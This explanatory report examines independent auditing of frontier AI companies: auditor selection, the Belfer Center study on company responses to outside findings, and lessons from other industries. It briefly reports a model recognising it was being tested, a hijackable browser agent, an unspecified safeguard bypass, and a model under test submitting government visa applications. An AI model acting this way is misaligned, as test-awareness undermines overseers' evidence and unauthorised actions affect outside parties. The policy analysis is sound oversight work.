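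Redactions are also disputed. Amodei's proposal would give evaluators at Anthropic the right to publish. Anthropic could remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but not a finding just because it was unfavourable. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes two sceptics. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, thinks reserving a right to redact defeats the purpose. Lilian Edwards, a professor of law, expects companies to decide what to redact for political and commercial reasons. The letter also allows redactions for intellectual property. Under either set of terms, someone has to judge whether a company's claim of secrecy is genuine, but neither Amodei's terms, as Krywko reports them, nor the letter gives that decision to an outsider.

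Chiodo and Edwards also worry that evaluators who work beside a company's staff every day may make friends there and find it harder to criticise the company. Edwards calls this problem "cultural capture". Replacing evaluators regularly would reduce this risk, but each new team would need time to learn how the company works.

The table compares these arrangements with the two systems in Gujarat.

| Arrangement | Who selects the auditor | Who pays | Who checks the auditor | Who gets the findings |
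|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant | The regulator, mostly on paper | The plant and the regulator |
| Gujarat, experiment | Researchers, at random | A central pool | Independent colleges, on 20% of readings | The plant and the regulator |
| New York City law | The employer | The employer | A city agency sets the rules | The public gets a summary |
| White House Accord | The company | The company | Nobody specified | A committee of the company's board |
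| Illinois law | The developer | The developer | The law sets rules on keeping results | The law sets rules on publication |
| AI Evaluator Forum letter | The company | Left open, but pay can't depend on findings | Other evaluators can disagree publicly | The board and the public, after limited redactions |

In every AI arrangement in the table, the company chooses the auditor, and no one routinely repeats any of the auditor's work.

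### The case for letting companies choose

Companies have good reasons to want to choose their own auditors. They have to protect the secrets that an auditor with deep access would see. They also know which skills an audit of their systems requires. A randomly assigned auditor might lack those skills, or might work closely with a competitor.

Public appointment of private auditors could also add bureaucracy, which *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) warns could cause delays and limit the supply of audits. Delays matter more in AI than in most industries because a company may release a new model before the audit of the last one begins. Appointed auditors can still have conflicts of interest if they sell the company other services. They may also get less access than a public body could demand, and may need security clearances for the most sensitive work.

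Reputation gives some auditors a reason to be honest even when the client chooses them. The Transparency Coalition argues that auditors stake their reputations on their work, citing the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving the accounts of Enron, an energy company that had committed fraud. But Andersen collapsed only after the fraud came out. In Gujarat, auditors won business with a reputation for leniency, because the plants chose them and did not want strict audits. Reputation should be a stronger incentive for honesty if banks, hospitals and insurers can read AI audits and refuse to rely on lenient auditors. The argument for letting companies choose their auditors is therefore stronger when auditors must publish their findings and the limits of what they examined.

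Financial auditing offers a compromise. Companies still choose and pay their auditors, but since 2002 a non-profit board in the United States has decided who may audit listed companies, and has investigated and fined auditors. Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with the power to withdraw accreditation. They also want standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and audit firms. They call for urgent work on payment models that would make auditors less dependent on their clients.

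*Outsider Oversight* (2022) favours having a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or a central fund pay it. An oversight board could also make companies change auditors regularly and ban auditors from selling other services to the companies they audit. Gujarat's experience suggests that such a board should repeat some of the auditors' work itself. The state could ban dishonest auditors, but that power achieved little when hardly anyone checked their readings.

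### The shortage of qualified auditors

All these proposals need qualified auditors. Chiodo argues that an audit team must match the development team role for role, because nobody can properly audit work they don't understand. Desai adds that an audit needs both technical evaluators, who understand models and how people attack them, and professional auditors, who know how to examine a company's controls and records.

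Six companies are due to hire auditors by the same date, and the AI Evaluator Forum wants every leading company to embed several organisations. METR's recent assessment of Anthropic occupied the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for about 11 weeks, and it mainly addressed one question. An audit of all the controls in the White House Accord would also have to cover hacking, biological and chemical risks, and whether models behave as intended.

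Higher fees might attract more auditors. In Gujarat, the researchers' fee was nearly twice the usual price, and more auditors applied than the study needed. But those auditors were already trained, whereas AI evaluators take time to train and can often get jobs at the companies they would audit. Brundage and colleagues suggest that organisations with different skills could form joint teams or subcontract parts of an audit, which would make better use of existing experts but wouldn't create more of them.

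Strict rules on independence would make the shortage of qualified auditors worse at first. Many of the people who best understand how AI companies train their most advanced models have worked at one, and a waiting period would delay their move into auditing. Barring auditors from other business with the companies they audit would exclude firms that already advise those companies. An oversight board could apply the strictest rules to the lead auditors, who write an audit's conclusions, and let others contribute technical help if they disclose their ties. The lead auditors would still need enough expertise to notice when that help was biased.

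## What companies and governments did with outside findings

Even an independent auditor with good access achieves little if nobody acts on the findings. In November 2026, Harvard's Belfer Center published *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* by Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler. The study counts how often there is public evidence that AI companies or governments responded to what outside evaluators found.

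### How the study counted findings

The researchers collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models, the most capable models of their time. The researchers then narrowed the list.

| Stage | Findings | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
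| All distinct findings | 1,120 | – |
| Adverse findings that may point to a credible safety hazard | 211 | 19% |
| Findings that met the criteria for significant risk | 179 | 85% |
| No specific and proportionate company response on public record | 154 | 86% |

To reach the second stage, a finding had to be empirical, unfavourable and about a model or developer that readers could identify. It also had to describe a possible hazard under the developers' own published safety frameworks, so a company can't easily object that the researchers judged it by a standard it never accepted. But the first of these frameworks, Anthropic's, dates from September 2023, and the earliest findings predate it. The requirement for an identifiable model or developer also makes some serious findings hard to track. METR's pilot report on four companies, for example, avoided inviting comparisons between them.

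The researchers set the criteria for significant risk in advance, so they could not change them after seeing which findings had received a response.

They counted a response only if the company publicly documented a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly linked it to the outside finding. For example, if an institute reported that a model gave useful instructions for growing a dangerous virus, a response would count if the company wrote that it had added a filter for such requests because of the report. Announcing that its next model had "stronger biological safeguards" would not be enough. The response also had to be proportionate to the risk, which takes more judgement to assess than the other conditions.

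Only 25 of the 179 significant findings (14%) passed this test. The other 154 (86%), which had no response, make up about 14% of everything the evaluators reported.

Governments also took up few of the findings. The researchers documented some use in policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, or 19%. In 39 of those 40 cases, the action was non-binding.

### A finding that led to a fix, and one that did not

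OpenAI's handling of two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that operates a web browser for its user, meets the study's definition of a response. In 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that tests AI models, found that an attacker who exploited the flaws and hijacked the agent could take over the computer it was using and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time. That September, OpenAI credited the Center and wrote that it had fixed the flaws within one business day of the report.

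These were mostly conventional security flaws, which engineers know how to fix and a company can confirm by repeating the attack. Findings about a model's tendencies rarely have such an obvious fix.

When Apollo Research tested GPT-6 Astra, the model often recognised that it was being tested, and Apollo warned that its low rates of misbehaviour were weak evidence of alignment. OpenAI included this warning in its own report on Astra and released the model in September 2026, just after the period the study covers. The problem had no quick fix, but OpenAI could have given Apollo more than three days for testing, or released Astra to fewer people at first.

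### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

The most prominent binding action of the period was a U.S. order against two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and it may be the one binding case that the study counted. *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on 13 June that the government had imposed export controls on both models, citing national security, and that Anthropic had disabled them for all its customers. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) adds that the order blocked foreign nationals from using the models and came only days after Anthropic unveiled them.

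A way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards seems to have prompted the order. *U.S. Orders Anthropic to Disable Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (Eastman, 2026) quotes Anthropic's understanding that the government "believes it has become aware of a method of bypassing" the safeguards. The case fits the study's description well if an outside evaluator found that method. Otherwise, the study's binding case is probably a different one.

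The order shows how fast a government can act on a finding when it has the legal power. It was also blunt, because customers everywhere lost both models. AFP's *US order cutting access to Anthropic's AI models sparks criticism* (2026) describes many objections. Two weeks later the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations that defend computer networks or run infrastructure. Judging whether the order was proportionate would require knowing how serious the bypass was, and how much worse it was than those people regularly find in other companies' models.

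### How much companies may have fixed without saying so

The study measures what companies put on public record. They may fix a problem without announcing it, or announce the fix without crediting the finder. The result therefore combines two quantities:

share with a documented response = share fixed × share of fixes that the company documents and credits

Companies publicly documented and credited fixes for 14% of the significant findings. If they document and credit half of their fixes, they fixed 28% of those findings. If they do so for one in five, they fixed 70%, and if for one in seven, they fixed about all of them. The study can't distinguish between these possibilities, so the Belfer Center team concludes only that there is limited public evidence that developers consistently respond "attributably and verifiably".

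Companies have some good reasons for silence about their fixes. A detailed account of a new filter helps people who want to evade it. A later model may also improve because of many changes to its training, and even the company may not know which one mattered. The AI Security Institute and Anthropic, for example, could not agree whether later Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 because they were better trained or because they were better at detecting tests. A researcher looking for fixes attributed to outside findings would have trouble classifying that case even with both investigations.

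Other reasons are less admirable. Admitting that an outsider found a serious flaw is embarrassing and raises questions about why the company's own tests missed it.

The sample may also make companies look worse or better than they are. If an evaluator under contract finds a flaw before release and the company fixes it, the evaluator may never publish anything, and the study would miss both the finding and the fix. The study would also miss a damaging finding that a company had redacted. Nobody knows which kind of omission is more common.

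The 154 findings without a response are also not independent failures, because reports contain about 2.5 findings each on average and a company that ignored one report could account for several. The time to respond before the study came out varied from less than four months for findings from August 2026 to about three years for those from 2023.

The definition favors the companies in one way, because it requires a documented mitigation but no evidence that the mitigation worked. An announced filter that attackers defeated within a week would still count among the 25.

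As of early December 2026, no AI company appears to have published a reply to the study. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) is the closest thing to a defence, though it is older and more general. It argues that outside assessments validate OpenAI's safety claims, protect against blind spots and increase transparency. A company could support the claim about blind spots by listing the ones outsiders found and what it did about each. The list would also settle much of the uncertainty about silent fixes.

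### How a finding reaches a company's release decision

Outside findings can be used most directly in a company's own risk assessments. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) says its members assess risk in two stages, first measuring what a model can do and then judging whether the safeguards are good enough. Internal teams run both stages, and outside assessments can support either. The company's own team therefore decides how much weight to give an outside finding.

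A team that takes an outside finding seriously may still lack the authority to delay a release. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, which grades companies on safety, found that some safety frameworks lack independent audits and don't make clear who has the authority to decide. If a framework doesn't specify who must decide what to do when a test goes badly, the evaluator may not know whom to convince.

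Embedding evaluators in a company brings them closer to its decision-makers but doesn't give them authority over decisions. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings carry little weight in decisions about development. Apollo proposes organising the work around the developer's own safety claims, which evaluators would try to verify or falsify and then report on publicly. A company can dismiss a worrying test result more easily than a finding that one of its published claims is false.

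*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that evaluators report findings to the developer first. They could then take a finding further, for example to a senior employee, an oversight body or the government. Unless the evaluator and the company agree on these steps before the work starts, an evaluator whose warning is ignored has to choose between keeping quiet and breaching a confidentiality agreement.

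A company may be right to discount an outside finding. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports doubts about the state of the science and the evaluators' independence. AI auditors also raise many false alarms. But if a company doesn't explain why it discounted a finding, outsiders can't tell whether it considered the finding or ignored it.

### Model reports and incident reports

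Companies usually publish a report with each major model, and many of these reports summarise outside tests. Publication lets customers and other researchers use the findings. It also ends most companies' obligations to the evaluator, as Apollo's experience with Astra suggests. The company writes the report and chooses what to include, and the model is normally on sale by the time anyone reads it.

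Findings have more effect when they refer to a standard. The Center for Democracy and Technology (2025) points out that assessing a system against a defined standard can lead to required repairs or determine whether the system may be sold. A finding that a model recognised half of the alignment tests it was given has no such consequence by itself, but it would delay a release if the company had promised beforehand not to rely on tests that the model recognises more than, say, 10% of the time.

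Officials probably find it easier to act on a report of an incident that has already happened than on a test result about what might happen, though the evidence here is a single case. In October 2026 an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications on a government website, according to a State Department spokesman. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that this incident prompted the first action by the White House's AI task force. The incident got the task force's attention at once, whereas forty adverse findings had some uptake in policy over more than three years, and only one of them led to anything binding.

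Incident reporting does not cover dangers that evaluators catch early. If a test shows that a model could help someone attack a power station, there is no incident to report until someone tries it. Company commitments to warn governments about such capabilities also tend to depend on the company's own judgement. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), Google DeepMind's safety framework applies when "we assess" that a model has reached a critical capability level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. In that event, Google writes, "we aim to share relevant information with appropriate government authorities". Even if an outsider convinced everyone else that the model had reached that level, Google would have no commitment to tell anybody until it agreed. The institute found no framework at Google DeepMind for reporting serious incidents.

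### Regulators and courts

If a company rejects a finding, a regulator could still act on it, provided the regulator had the power and knew what to do. The British AI Security Institute lacks that power. In the United States, President Trump signed an order in June 2026 that set up a process to vet models for national-security risks for up to 30 days before release. O'Brien reports that participation was voluntary and the framework unfinished. Even so, at the government's request, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol that month to customers the administration had approved. The company said such a process should not become "the long-term default".

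Evaluators outside government have had little chance to influence these decisions, because they don't know the criteria. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) describes how Protect Democracy, an American non-profit, requested the framework under freedom-of-information law and sued to get it. The government handed over 132 pages, which Marcus, a longstanding critic of the AI industry, thought revealed very little. An evaluator who found that a model could write working malware could not tell whether the result fell above or below the government's limit. There may be good reasons to keep some test questions secret, since companies could train models to pass them, but those reasons apply less to the threshold for blocking a model.

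Courts work more slowly than regulators but don't depend on a regulator's willingness to act. *Using Accountability Inputs* (2024), from the American government agency NTIA, names liability, regulatory enforcement and market initiatives as three structures through which evaluations could have consequences. A person injured by a product usually has to show that the product was defective, or in a negligence claim that the maker was careless, and that this caused the injury. A published finding could help prove the defect or carelessness, because it is evidence of a flaw and shows that the company had reason to know of the risk. It helps much less in proving causation. If a model that failed a public test for unsafe medical advice later gives a patient bad advice, the patient still has to prove that this advice, and not the illness, caused the harm.

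A court also generally needs a claimant who has already suffered harm or is about to, which is too late for a catastrophic risk. The prospect of lawsuits gives companies another reason to keep quiet about fixes, since a statement that an evaluator had warned them could become evidence of what they knew. In American federal courts, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence partly addresses this by barring claimants from using a repair made after an injury to prove negligence, but it does not cover a public admission made before the injury.

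### What other industries require

Brundage and colleagues argue that leading AI companies face less rigorous outside scrutiny than food suppliers, makers of consumer products or companies that publish financial statements. The Belfer Center study compares the organisations that evaluate AI with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. It concludes that AI needs formal mechanisms for access, response, remediation, verification and follow-up. American law and practice include examples of each.

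| Mechanism | Example from another industry | Most outside evaluations of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspectors may enter drug factories | The company agrees the terms |
| Response | The transport secretary has 90 days to answer a safety recommendation from crash investigators | The company need not reply |
| Remediation | An audit firm has 12 months to correct faults in its quality controls before its overseer publishes them | The company decides whether to fix the problem |
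| Verification | The FDA checks a firm's corrections before it closes a warning letter | Readers usually rely on the company's word |
| Follow-up | Crash investigators keep a public record of what became of each recommendation | Researchers have to reconstruct the record |

The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, has the arrangement most relevant to bodies such as the AI Security Institute. The board can't order anyone to adopt its recommendations. But when it sends one to the transport secretary, the secretary must by law reply in writing, stating whether the department will adopt it fully, partly or not at all, and giving reasons for any refusal. Evaluators with no power over AI companies could benefit from a similar duty to reply. The American rule binds only the department, so a law for AI would have to extend the duty to private companies.

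Finance has a rule for when a company ignores an outside evaluator's warning. If an auditor reports to a listed company's board that managers have failed to deal with a serious illegal act, the board has one business day to inform the securities regulator. If the auditor receives no proof that it did, the law requires the auditor to send the regulator its own report by the next business day, so the auditor does not have to decide whether to break confidentiality.

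A company must show that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* objects that evaluators accept the opposite arrangement for AI, in which companies carry on until a third party shows that a particular system is dangerous. On this view, the burden of proof would stay on the public even if companies responded to more outside findings. The objection is strong where a failure could be catastrophic. But a drug trial tests one product for stated uses, and nobody yet knows how to run an equivalent trial for a model that people can use for almost anything. Until someone does, requiring companies to prove safety would in practice mean either a ban or a weak test that everyone passes.

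The other industries also had settled standards to enforce. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* describes how American financial auditing took several decades to acquire common accounting rules, licences and an overseer, usually after a crisis. NTIA's *Learning from other models* warns, citing companies' environmental and social ratings, that assessments using many different standards may not give comparable or actionable results. The 1,120 findings in the Belfer study came from hundreds of reports, each with its own methods, and a company forced to address every finding would waste effort on some that were wrong.

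Requiring companies to reply to outside findings would be easier to justify than requiring them to fix the problems. A company could say that it had fixed the problem or planned to, or explain why it disagreed. Evaluators could then test the fix or answer the objection. If a company feared that publishing the details would help attackers, lawmakers could copy the approach of the overseer of American audit firms, which keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls private for a year and publishes them only if the firm hasn't corrected the faults by then. Under a similar rule, an AI company would have a reason to fix the problem quickly, and an outside body would know whether it had.
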